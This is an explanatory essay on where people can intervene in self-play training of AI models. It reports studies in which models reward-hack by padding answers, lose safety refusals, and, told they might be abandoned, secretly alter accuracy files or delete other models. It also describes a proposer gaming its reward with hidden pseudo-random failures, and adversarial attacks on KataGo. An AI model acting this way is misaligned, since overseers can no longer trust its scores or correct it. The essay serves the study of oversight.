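# Human oversight of self-play training: where people should intervene and what they should be shown

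## How self-play training works and where a person can step in

Self-play trains an AI model by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself, or work on tasks that such copies have written. It became known through programs for board games. Researchers now also use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write practice problems for themselves and learn from solving them. Self-play is attractive because it needs little human data, and sometimes none. This also makes the training harder to supervise, because the model's behaviour can change many times between human decisions. Few experiments have directly studied people reviewing self-play, so much of the evidence on how to supervise it comes from other kinds of training and from research on people who monitor other automated systems.

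### Policies, rewards and rounds

A *policy* is the trained model, seen as a rule that turns a situation into an action, such as a board position into a move or a question into an answer. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. The *reward* is a score that some procedure gives to what the policy did. An *attempt* (technically, a rollout) is one complete game or try at a task, from start to score. After a batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the policy's numbers so that whatever earned an above-average reward becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

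A *round* is one pass through the loop (generate tasks or games, score them, train on the results). Each round produces a *candidate*, a new version of the policy that has not yet replaced the current one. *Promotion* is the decision to replace the current policy with the candidate. Many systems promote candidates automatically and immediately, which makes it easy to forget that promotion is a decision.

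The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules and no human games, so its first moves were random. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and this search usually found a stronger move than the policy's first guess. When a game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then made the policy more likely to choose the moves the search had picked and better at predicting the winner, and the next games used the improved policy. After about three days and 4.9 million games, with nobody intervening, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi. For AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and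 colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped a test that each new AlphaGo Zero policy had to pass before it replaced the previous one.

People could leave these programs alone once the games began because the rules of a board game determine, in every case, which moves are legal, when play stops and who has won. Language has no such rules, so a language model that trains on problems it generates needs some other way to separate good answers from bad ones.

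### Absolute Zero, step by step

One way out is to stick to short computer programs, since running a program settles what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, take a single language model and prompt it in two roles, a *proposer* that writes tasks and a *solver* that attempts them. Each task has three parts: a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Hiding one part makes a puzzle. With the output hidden, the solver has to predict what the program will do. With the input hidden, it has to find an input that leads to the given output. With the program hidden, it has to write one that fits a set of input-output pairs. A round then runs like this:

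1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks, drawn at random from a store, and an instruction to write something different. For the first two kinds of puzzle it writes a program and an input. For the third it gets an existing program and writes new inputs, plus a short message that describes the program.
2. A Python interpreter checks the proposal. The program must run without error and return something. It must not use any package on a list of those that could harm the computing environment. It must give the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the correct answer.
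3. Valid tasks go into the store, whatever reward they earn later.
4. The solver attempts the tasks and the interpreter marks its answers.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and one training update changes the single model behind them.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the proposer wrote a program that searches a list of numbers for a stretch that adds up to a target, and the interpreter recorded the output 1. The solver was asked for an input that would produce that output. It worked through several lists by hand before settling on 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer still counted because the interpreter compares outputs.

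The checks are simple and have gaps. Two runs cannot prove that a program always behaves the same way. A program that returns a random whole number from 1 to 100 would pass about one time in a hundred. The third kind of puzzle also comes with a free-text message from the proposer to the solver, and Zhao and colleagues put no constraint on that message.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer in the required format earns −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver fares. The system has the solver try the task several times and takes the share of successes, *s*:

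reward = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1; otherwise reward = 1 − *s*

| Solver's success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |

A task that the solver always gets right teaches it nothing, and neither does one that it never gets right, hence the zeros. (A proposal that fails the interpreter's checks earns −1.)

Zhao and colleagues say that this formula rewards tasks of moderate difficulty the most, which is roughly right, but only because the solver gets few attempts at each task. The reward itself keeps rising as the task gets harder, up to 0.99 for a task the solver gets right once in a hundred attempts, and drops to zero when every attempt fails. Suppose the solver has a chance *p* of solving a task and makes eight independent attempts. The expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, where the second term accounts for the cases in which all eight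 fail. This peaks at about 0.65, when *p* is about 0.26, while a task with a *p* of 0.01 gets only 0.07 on average. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a *p* of about 0.06. An engineer who raised the number of attempts merely to measure success more accurately would therefore also make the curriculum harder, probably without meaning to.

Self-play training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on a set of mathematics and coding benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, without using any human-written tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that the method still needs oversight, because one of their models produced some worrying reasoning.

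### When a model does the scoring

Self-play on open-ended requests, such as for a letter of condolence or a piece of advice, needs a third role, a *judge* that scores the answers, because an interpreter cannot mark them as it can a program. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a fixed reward model, a separate model that only scores answers. Their solver produces several answers to each query and learns from how each one's score compares with the average. The proposer, which they call a challenger, receives the negative of that average as its reward. Unlike Absolute Zero, which gives the proposer zero reward when the solver always fails, this scheme rewards the challenger most for a query that no answer could satisfy. Some runs degenerated into nonsense until the team added a second score for quality.

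Some newer systems train the judge as well. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge limits progress because the solver can learn only the distinctions the judge already makes. Once the judge can't tell the solver's answers apart, they provide no training signal. Each round trains the challenger for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8. With a trained judge, their smaller model kept improving through the tenth round. With a frozen judge, it kept pace with that version for about three rounds and then levelled off.

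Chu and colleagues train the judge in J-Zero on pairs of answers whose order they fix by assumption. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single go. When they had an outside model compare the answers, the supposedly better answer in the subtask pairs won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth. By that measure, most of the subtask labels were backwards early in the run. Benchmark scores rose anyway, so the damage cannot have been large, but it took a comparison from outside the training loop to find the problem. A trained judge also makes scores harder for a human overseer to compare across rounds, because a score of 0.8 in round 2 and a score of 0.8 in round 9 come from different judges.

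### Six places to intervene

An *intervention point* is a step in the loop where a person can change, block, approve or stop something. A self-play run has six, described below in the order they occur.

A person can first step in when the goals and rules are set, including what the run is for, how the reward works, which packages the programs may not use, and how many attempts each task gets. The next place to step in is the tasks and data. Absolute Zero started from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model produced everything after that. A person could start it from other programs or remove tasks from the store later. The proposer draws its examples from the store, so a bad task left there can keep influencing new ones long after the round that produced it.

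The third point is the single action inside an attempt, such as running a command or deleting a file. *Blocking* stops an action before it takes effect, and Absolute Zero's list of forbidden packages is a crude automatic version. The fourth point is scoring, where a person can mark a sample of attempts, correct the judge's training pairs, or test whether the checking program checks what it should.

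Promotion comes fifth, when the round is over and a candidate exists. The last point is stopping the run and, if necessary, *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier version together with its data, memory and settings. Chu and colleagues handled the stop and part of the rollback by rule, with no person involved. They stopped training as soon as the average score on either of their two groups of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the last version saved before the decline. To resume training from that version, they would also need the challenger and the judge that went with it.

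The errors a person can catch depend on what they check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in use rather than in training, notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the steps, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Similarly, in self-play, a person who approves the reward formula will not see the odd program that exploits it, and someone who reads programs all day may never notice that the formula was a mistake.

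### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of oversight usually classify people by their position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a human *in the loop* as approving each decision, a human *on the loop* as watching and intervening in exceptional cases, and a human *over the loop* as setting the objectives and reviewing overall results. Each role has a typical way of failing. A person with too many decisions to approve starts approving them without checking, a person watching for a long time loses attention, and a person reviewing overall results learns of problems late.

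People use "human in the loop" to mean different things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions. In aviation, the human prevents harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an act with serious consequences. In machine learning, the human may only supply feedback for further training. So the phrase covers both an engineer who can halt a training run and a contractor who labels examples for a judge but can't halt the run.

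Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce its result without them, they are in the loop, and Baum and Laux call this a gate. If the process continues by default and the person can only interrupt or correct it, they are on the loop, and the arrangement is a switch. The two can look the same to a reviewer who decides on promotion using a screen with "approve" and "reject" buttons. In one set-up, the candidate waits until somebody approves it. In another, it takes over after six hours unless somebody rejects it. The screen and the evidence are identical, but if the reviewer does not respond, the first run stalls and the second goes ahead with an unreviewed model.

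The answer also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, though the driver can adjust the braking settings beforehand. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing and over the loop for braking (Baum and Laux treat this last position as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop). An engineer can likewise hold all three positions in self-play training, so saying that the training "has a human in the loop" doesn't specify what she does. She is in the loop for promotion if she approves every candidate, on the loop for the run as a whole if she watches the scores and can stop it, and over the loop for what programs may do if she wrote the list of forbidden packages beforehand.

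Baum and Laux wrote about systems already in use, so applying their terminology to training is a stretch, though a fairly natural one. They count setting terms in advance as oversight only if the person can look at the results and revise the terms; otherwise it is just design. By that standard, writing down the rules of Go was design, while a list of forbidden packages is oversight if somebody reconsiders it between rounds.

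The timing of review matters in a similar way. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports a study in which tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Their feedback comes too late for the logged conversation and can only improve later ones. Likewise, a reviewer who samples attempts after the model has trained on them can only improve later training. If the training step waits for the review, the reviewer can keep the model from training on a bad attempt, without reading any faster.

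In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the oversight of AI agents must rest on terms set in advance. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and checking only broad patterns reveals some harms after they have happened. They would therefore put more of the human effort before the agent acts and after it has finished, and keep live intervention for conditions agreed beforehand. The paper, which traces the term "over the loop" to a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber, makes a philosophical argument about deployed agents and does not report experiments on training. Its approach fits the inside of a self-play round well, because attempts come far too fast for anyone to follow. It fits promotion less well, because a run divided into rounds has natural pauses, unlike an agent that answers email all day.

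### A 50-round example

An invented example can show what these choices require. A company trains a coding model by self-play for 50 rounds, one every six hours, so the run lasts twelve and a half days. Each round has 10,000 tasks with 8 attempts at each, or 80,000 attempts in total, and produces one candidate. The company can spare 16 reviewer-hours a day, which gives each of the day's four candidates 4 reviewer-hours.

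| Intervention point | What a person could do | How often it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | Set the reward, the number of attempts, the forbidden commands | Once, and at each revision |
| Tasks and data | Remove or add a task | 10,000 tasks per round |
| Single actions | Block a command during an attempt | At least 80,000 times per round, if every attempt runs a command |
| Scoring | Check the mark an attempt received | 80,000 marks per round |
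| Promotion | Approve or refuse the candidate | Once per round |
| Stopping and rollback | Halt the run, restore an earlier version | At any time |

Spread evenly over the attempts in a round, 4 hours of review comes to 0.18 seconds each. A reviewer who takes two minutes to read an attempt properly can read 120 of them, or 0.15% of the round, with no time left for the tasks, the scoring or the candidate itself. Over the whole run, the company has 200 reviewer-hours for 4 million attempts. If two people work consecutive eight-hour shifts, nobody is on duty for the other eight hours of the day, and at least one candidate a day will finish during that time. A gate holds that candidate until morning and delays the run, while a switch with a six-hour limit can let it through before anyone has looked at it.

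## What goes wrong when self-play runs without human correction

The company in the 50-round example has 200 reviewer-hours for 4 million attempts, so it needs to know which failures require a person. A simple rule can catch failures that lower the scores engineers already track. In J-Zero, for example, a rule stopped training once benchmark scores began to fall. Other failures don't change the scores, or even raise them, so people can find them only by looking at something besides the scores.

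### Failures that show in the scores

The mildest failure is that the model stops improving. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports on two mathematics models that trained over several iterations on answers they had labelled themselves, a looser form of self-play than Absolute Zero's. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average benchmark score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. After that, further training added little or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the models' own labels had accumulated.

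Anyone who runs the benchmarks can see a plateau like that, but the marks inside the training loop are a poorer guide because they depend on how hard the tasks are. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used self-play for open-ended tasks such as summaries and plans. Its proposer drew on Wikipedia articles, and a frozen copy of the starting model acted as judge. When the proposer stopped training after the first round, the solver's average mark climbed to 0.71 by the third because the solver had outgrown its tasks. Its benchmark average rose by only 0.8 points over those two rounds, compared with 3.4 points when the proposer kept training too. In that more successful run, the marks stayed close to 0.5.

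Kwan and colleagues also removed two safeguards, one at a time, to see what each had been preventing. When they removed a check that every task was about its source article, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that still earned it a good reward. When they instead removed a penalty for very long answers, the solver padded its answers, because the judge tended to favour long ones. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing what it was supposed to measure.

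The starting model averaged 37.7 on the benchmarks. After three rounds, the full system reached 43.1, the version without the task check 37.4, and the version without the length penalty 32.8. All three had scored similarly through the second round, so good results at that point did not predict the later drop. The drop was obvious once it happened, though, and a rule that stops the run and restores an earlier version would have limited the damage.

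### Failures that the scores miss

Benchmarks for mathematics or coding do not measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-play weakens these refusals. They compared each of the published Absolute Zero models, which have 7 or 14 billion parameters, with the model it had started from. One of their tests, HarmBench, consists of 400 harmful requests, which they gave to the models without any tricks to get round a refusal. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. In another test, they asked the coding models for malicious code in 160 different ways. Every model was less safe after self-play. Shao and colleagues then repeated the training for two of the 7-billion-parameter models and ran HarmBench every 10 steps during the 200-step runs. The share of safe answers declined gradually.

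The tasks the models wrote for themselves contained no explicitly harmful material, so a reviewer who screened the training data for bad content would have found nothing to remove. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow and wears off as a model keeps learning. If so, self-play itself may not be the cause. Comparing the models before and after self-play cannot separate its effect from that of any long training on code alone.

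Either way, the damage was hard to undo. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers on a 400-request test from 59.5% to 62.75%, a gain of 13 answers that still left it below its original level. Measuring the decline is much easier. In the 50-round example, testing every candidate on 400 requests would increase the number of attempts by half a percent.

Testing at regular intervals suits a slow decline, but Shao and colleagues also saw a sudden one in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent learned from a memory of past cases while the model itself stayed fixed. Its behaviour held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Some time in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This was not self-play, and the researchers used only ten queries for each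 test. But a self-play system that keeps a memory could presumably go wrong in the same way, and restoring the model without also restoring its memory would not fix the problem.

Training against an opponent does not have to erode safety. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model learns to write prompts that elicit harmful answers while another learns to resist them. The trained defender withstood established attacks that adapt to their target much better than the comparison models did. So the effect on safety depends on what the game rewards, and here its designers chose to reward safety.

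Rewards also usually ignore the reasoning a model writes before its answer. During the Absolute Zero experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". Their reward depends on the answer and its format, so the model loses no reward for disturbing reasoning if the answer is right. They give an example but no rate, so readers can't tell whether self-play made such reasoning more common. Benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

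Models can also take harmful actions during training, which is more serious. For *The Missing Half* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained eight small models on ordinary coding problems, rewarding code that passed the tests. They used 108 prompts that added background information to the instructions, for instance that a certain file records the model's accuracy and that the developers may abandon a model that does badly. A third of the prompts told the model outright to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only the background. A run counted as risky if the model did something harmful at least once, such as changing the accuracy file or deleting another model. With only the background, 74.4% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's runs were risky, compared with between 3.3% and 29.2% for the other seven models.

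The 74.4% is less alarming than it looks, because a single bad attempt in a whole run is enough to count and the researchers had planted the temptation. In a longer run, the reward for correct code suppressed the behaviour. The model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so it failed the tests, and the share of risky attempts fell quickly to a low level, though not to zero. Zhang and colleagues expect that a more capable model could write a working solution that also contains the harmful code. The risky share rose when they added a reward for following instructions, which is hardly surprising because the instructions told the model to leak data.

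These experiments weren't self-play either, but one comes close. Three copies of the Llama model trained side by side and were told in their instructions that only the most accurate would go on to the next stage. Their recorded accuracies were 75%, 80% and 70%. All three copies secretly altered the accuracy files in some runs, and the copy in the lead did so least often. A self-play run that promotes candidates by a recorded score sets up much the same contest. If the policy's programs can write to the file that holds the score, the score is no longer evidence of how well a candidate performs.

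### Beating a copy of oneself

Self-play tests a policy only against itself, so it can miss weaknesses that a different opponent would exploit. Idealised versions of self-play converge on an unexploitable strategy in a game like Go, but KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has not reached one. It learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

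The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring before KataGo detects the danger. Human experts have learned the trick and beaten KataGo with it unaided. The trick also works on several other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

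From December 2022, KataGo's developer corrected for this by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that contained the trap. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries that beat the improved versions. Most used a variant of the ring, but one used a quite different sequence in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Tseng and colleagues also built their own defence, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

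| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, hand-written positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
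| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences blocked the attacks that KataGo had trained on, and when KataGo searched deeply, the ring attack won less often than it had in 2022. But the newly trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. A Go program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot and therefore never exploits it. They inferred this cause by elimination and did not test it directly, though it fits the facts well.

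A person watching KataGo's training games probably would not have caught the problem, because the two copies were unlikely to set the trap for each other. Finding it took a program built to look for weaknesses. People were more useful afterwards, because they could see what the attacks had in common. A human who understands one ring attack can handle the variants about equally well, whereas KataGo's defence against one variant did not reliably work against the others.

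### Habits that people do not share

In Go, both players agree on what winning means, and neither needs the other's help. When a policy has to cooperate, training it with copies of itself can produce habits that work only with partners that share them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed this well before self-play became common for language models. It used a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a dish as many times as they can before time runs out.

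Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others with a partner that imitated people, based on recordings of human games. They then paired each agent with a second imitation human, built from recordings they had held back. The self-play agents did very well with themselves but far worse with this partner, and the agents trained with an imitation human did much better with it than the self-play agents did. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

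A human's mistake can help the agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In a competitive example from the paper, the agent picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it counts on the human to make the best move, but the human errs and both get 1. Similarly, in the kitchen, the agent goes to fetch a dish, assuming that the human nearer the onions will handle the pot, but the human goes for a dish too.

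Later work has made self-play partners more varied, so that the final agent cannot rely on one set of habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents, two of which had trained on a range of conventions. One of those two was the only agent to score higher than an expert human partner. The habits of plain self-play suited about half of the situations where conventions mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares newer methods with 73 human players, so researchers are still working on the problem. An agent's self-play score does not reveal this problem, because its partner shares all its habits.

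Human language is also a convention that models may abandon during self-play. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. They argue that long self-play with no anchor in human language is an unpromising way to train a model that should communicate well with people. Two copies of a model can exchange information in many possible codes, and a code made for one task will usually be more efficient than English. Even if the copies started with English, nothing in the reward would keep them using it. Wei and colleagues compare this to closed teams of engineers whose writing fills up with abbreviations until outsiders can't follow it.

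Their own results show no sign of such drift. The solver received its tasks as software tests, with no description in English, yet its scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks that involve fixing problems people had described in English. But the run was fairly short, at 150 training steps, and the benchmarks measure whether the repair works, not whether people can understand the model's explanation of it.

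### Do checkable rewards make oversight unnecessary?

Zhao and colleagues write that an environment which can check answers allows reliable self-improvement "entirely without human intervention". They still see a need for oversight, but it is tempting to conclude that there is none, and that would follow from four premises:

1. The checker marks attempts correctly, and the policy cannot interfere with it.
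2. The proposer's tasks cover what the policy should learn.
3. Success in training carries over to the opponents, partners and tasks that the policy meets in use.
4. Anything else that people care about in the policy's behaviour either affects the marks or stays as it was.

If all of these hold, a rising score means a better policy and a reviewer has nothing to add.

The premise about the checker is the most secure. Nobody disputes who won the games against KataGo. For software, the premise holds only because people take precautions against cheating. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before marking a repair, so that the solver cannot pass by editing the tests, and they delete the project's version history, so that it cannot look up the original code. The altered accuracy files in Zhang's experiments show that setting up a reward does not by itself prevent tampering.

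It is less certain that the tasks cover enough, and Wei and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. Their proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about a fifth of the time. It could reach that rate without creating a useful bug, by hiding code that makes the tests fail at random four times out of five. Requiring every program to behave the same way each time it runs would not prevent this, because the hidden code could derive its "random" number from the text of the solver's repair. The same repair would then always get the same result, but the solver would still learn nothing.

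A more mundane possibility is a proposer that sets only long multiplications and adds digits as the solver improves. Either case could look healthy from outside, because Kwan and colleagues also saw a steady, middling success rate in their best run. Wei and colleagues offer both as theoretical possibilities, but they observed a milder problem. When they simply asked for bugs, the proposer settled on trivial one-line changes, and more specific instructions produced better bugs.

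KataGo and Overcooked are both evidence against assuming that success in self-play carries over to other opponents and partners. KataGo's weakness is serious if someone has a reason to attack it, but it hardly affects people who just want a strong opponent. The Overcooked failure occurs with ordinary, well-meaning partners, so it is more worrying for an assistant that has to work with people.

The weakest of the four claims is that any behavior that doesn't affect the score stays the same. The Absolute Zero models became more willing to help with harmful requests even though a Python interpreter checked their answers. Better code checking would not have prevented this, because the interpreter didn't measure it. Someone had to decide to test refusals, but an automatic test could then measure them. This suggests that human effort should often go into choosing tests more than reading answers.

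The argument applies only to tasks with checkable answers, which is where Yu and colleagues find that self-play research has concentrated. For such tasks, it supports a narrower conclusion, that people don't need to write the tasks or mark individual attempts. Wei's self-play model outperformed a version that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests throughout training.

The broader conclusion is most nearly true where the checker stays in place after training. For example, a model might only write formal mathematical proofs, inside a secure environment, with a proof checker examining each one before anybody relies on it. A blind spot could then leave a theorem unproved, but the checker would reject a false proof. It would also make little difference whether the model would still refuse to write malicious software. If a company offers the same model as a chatbot, no proof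 checker examines its answers, so it matters both what blind spots the model has and whether it would refuse such a request.

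## Setting the goals, rules and example data

In the 50-round example, an engineer who changes the reward formula before the first round affects all 4 million attempts, perhaps with an afternoon's work, while a reviewer who marks one attempt corrects only that one. One formula can be used throughout a long training run, as it was for OpenAI Five, a self-play program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they wrote the reward once, from the team's knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments in ten months of training. The formula gave 5 points for a win, took away 1 when a character died, and added small amounts for things like collecting gold.

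If the team had chosen those smaller rewards badly, they would have noticed when the program started losing to people. A language model that invents its own questions doesn't play matches against people, so people have to guide it more through the examples they give it.

### Human examples for the proposer

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on example data in self-play. It introduces R-Few, a system designed to keep self-play from levelling off or drifting. R-Few extends R-Zero, whose proposer invents reasoning questions without starting from any human tasks. A code interpreter can't check the answers to most of these questions, so R-Zero has the solver answer each one several times and treats the most common answer as correct. R-Few adds a small pool of questions and answers from outside the self-play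 loop and uses it in two places.

The first use is in writing questions. Each time the proposer writes one, it sees between zero and five examples from the pool, drawn at random. With none, it works as it would in R-Zero. With a few, it tends to stay closer to the kind of question people ask. Its reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's eight attempts that count as correct:

reward = 1 − 2 × |*s* − 0.5| − a penalty for repetition

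Before the penalty, this value is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and it falls evenly to zero as the success rate moves towards 0% or 100%. Absolute Zero's formula instead favours harder tasks.

The pool also supplies training questions for the solver, mixed with the proposer's. R-Few keeps only the questions from either source that the solver gets right between 30% and 70% of the time. It doubles the weight of the human examples because there are so few of them. The filter also removes a human example from the solver's training once the solver has mastered it, although the proposer may still see it.

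Calling this pool "human" overstates people's role in choosing it. It is a random sample of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web, so people chose the dataset and the percentage but not the individual examples. The researchers tried samples of 1% and 5%. At two minutes an item, a company with the 200 reviewer-hours in the 50-round example could check the 1% sample in 77 hours, but the 5% sample would take 387.

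Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged its scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. They compared R-Few with other self-play systems, including SPICE, whose proposer writes questions from a large collection of documents. They also compared it with General-Reasoner, which was trained on all of WebInstruct without self-play.

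| Training | Material from outside the loop | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | None | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 55.1 |
| SPICE | Documents, no example questions | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 56.0 |
| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 56.7 |

R-Few's lead over General-Reasoner comes entirely from one benchmark of competition problems, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight benchmarks, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. With a smaller model of 4 billion parameters, General-Reasoner was well ahead, at 54.3 against 50.7. Still, with the larger model, R-Few roughly matched General-Reasoner using a twentieth of the data, which is a good result.

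It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the human examples, because no test removed only them. The researchers removed parts of the 5% version one at a time. The full system averaged 71.0 in mathematics and 38.9 in general reasoning. When they stopped training the proposer, these averages fell to 68.0 and 37.4. (The paper's text gives smaller losses than its table, apparently by quoting the wrong row.) The averages were 69.1 and 37.9 without a short warm-up that taught the proposer the required format, and 69.1 and 38.1 without the difficulty filter. The cleanest comparison is between the 1% and 5% versions, which differ only in the amount of data, and the 5% version scored 1.6 points higher. SPICE, which used no example questions, did about as well as the 1% version, so contact with any outside text may account for part of the benefit.

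The examples gave the engineers some control over the direction of training. When Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the pool from a single subject, scores tended to rise most in that subject, though mathematics examples helped in almost every subject. R-Few's questions also kept a steady length and variety. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions had become extremely long.

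A better rule can have some of the same effect without any examples. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while its questions became more repetitive. An engineer watching only the penalty would have thought variety was improving. The penalty compared only the wording of questions, and only within the current batch, so the proposer could avoid it by reusing a question from an earlier round or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program with neutral names and compares it with those from all earlier rounds. It also mixes some old questions back into the solver's training. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero usually stalled or declined after three.

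These results are all reasoning scores, so they don't measure whether the models still refused harmful requests, something the Absolute Zero models became worse at. An obvious experiment would be to add harmful requests to R-Few's pool. However, the difficulty filter would drop such a request from the solver's training as long as the model refused it more than 70% of the time, and bring it back only once refusals had become unreliable. A company would need to exempt these requests from the filter.

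### Repairing the data when people make mistakes

R-Few treats its human examples as correct. People who write examples in a hurry, or on subjects they barely understand, will get some wrong, and a model trained on those examples learns the mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines where further human effort helps most when examples contain such mistakes, though its experiments did not use self-play.

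The usual method is to show people pairs of the model's answers and train the policy directly on their preferences. Ye and colleagues used a common version of this, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat an error it has memorised.
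3. Ask a person to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the person prefers the new one, but change at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices made most confidently.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the repaired examples.

In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for the unreliable human. On school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with label refinement improved from 36.5% correct after the first round to 37.9% after the fourth, peaking at 38.5% in between. With DPO, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1%. Refinement also did better in the other three settings, which included database queries and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests.

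Ye and colleagues then tried it with real people, who had only one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another worker later replaced this with a model's correct answer. Each round took 1,000 comparisons at 30 to 60 seconds each, or 8 to 17 hours of work, which is roughly one day's review in the 50-round example. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO did.

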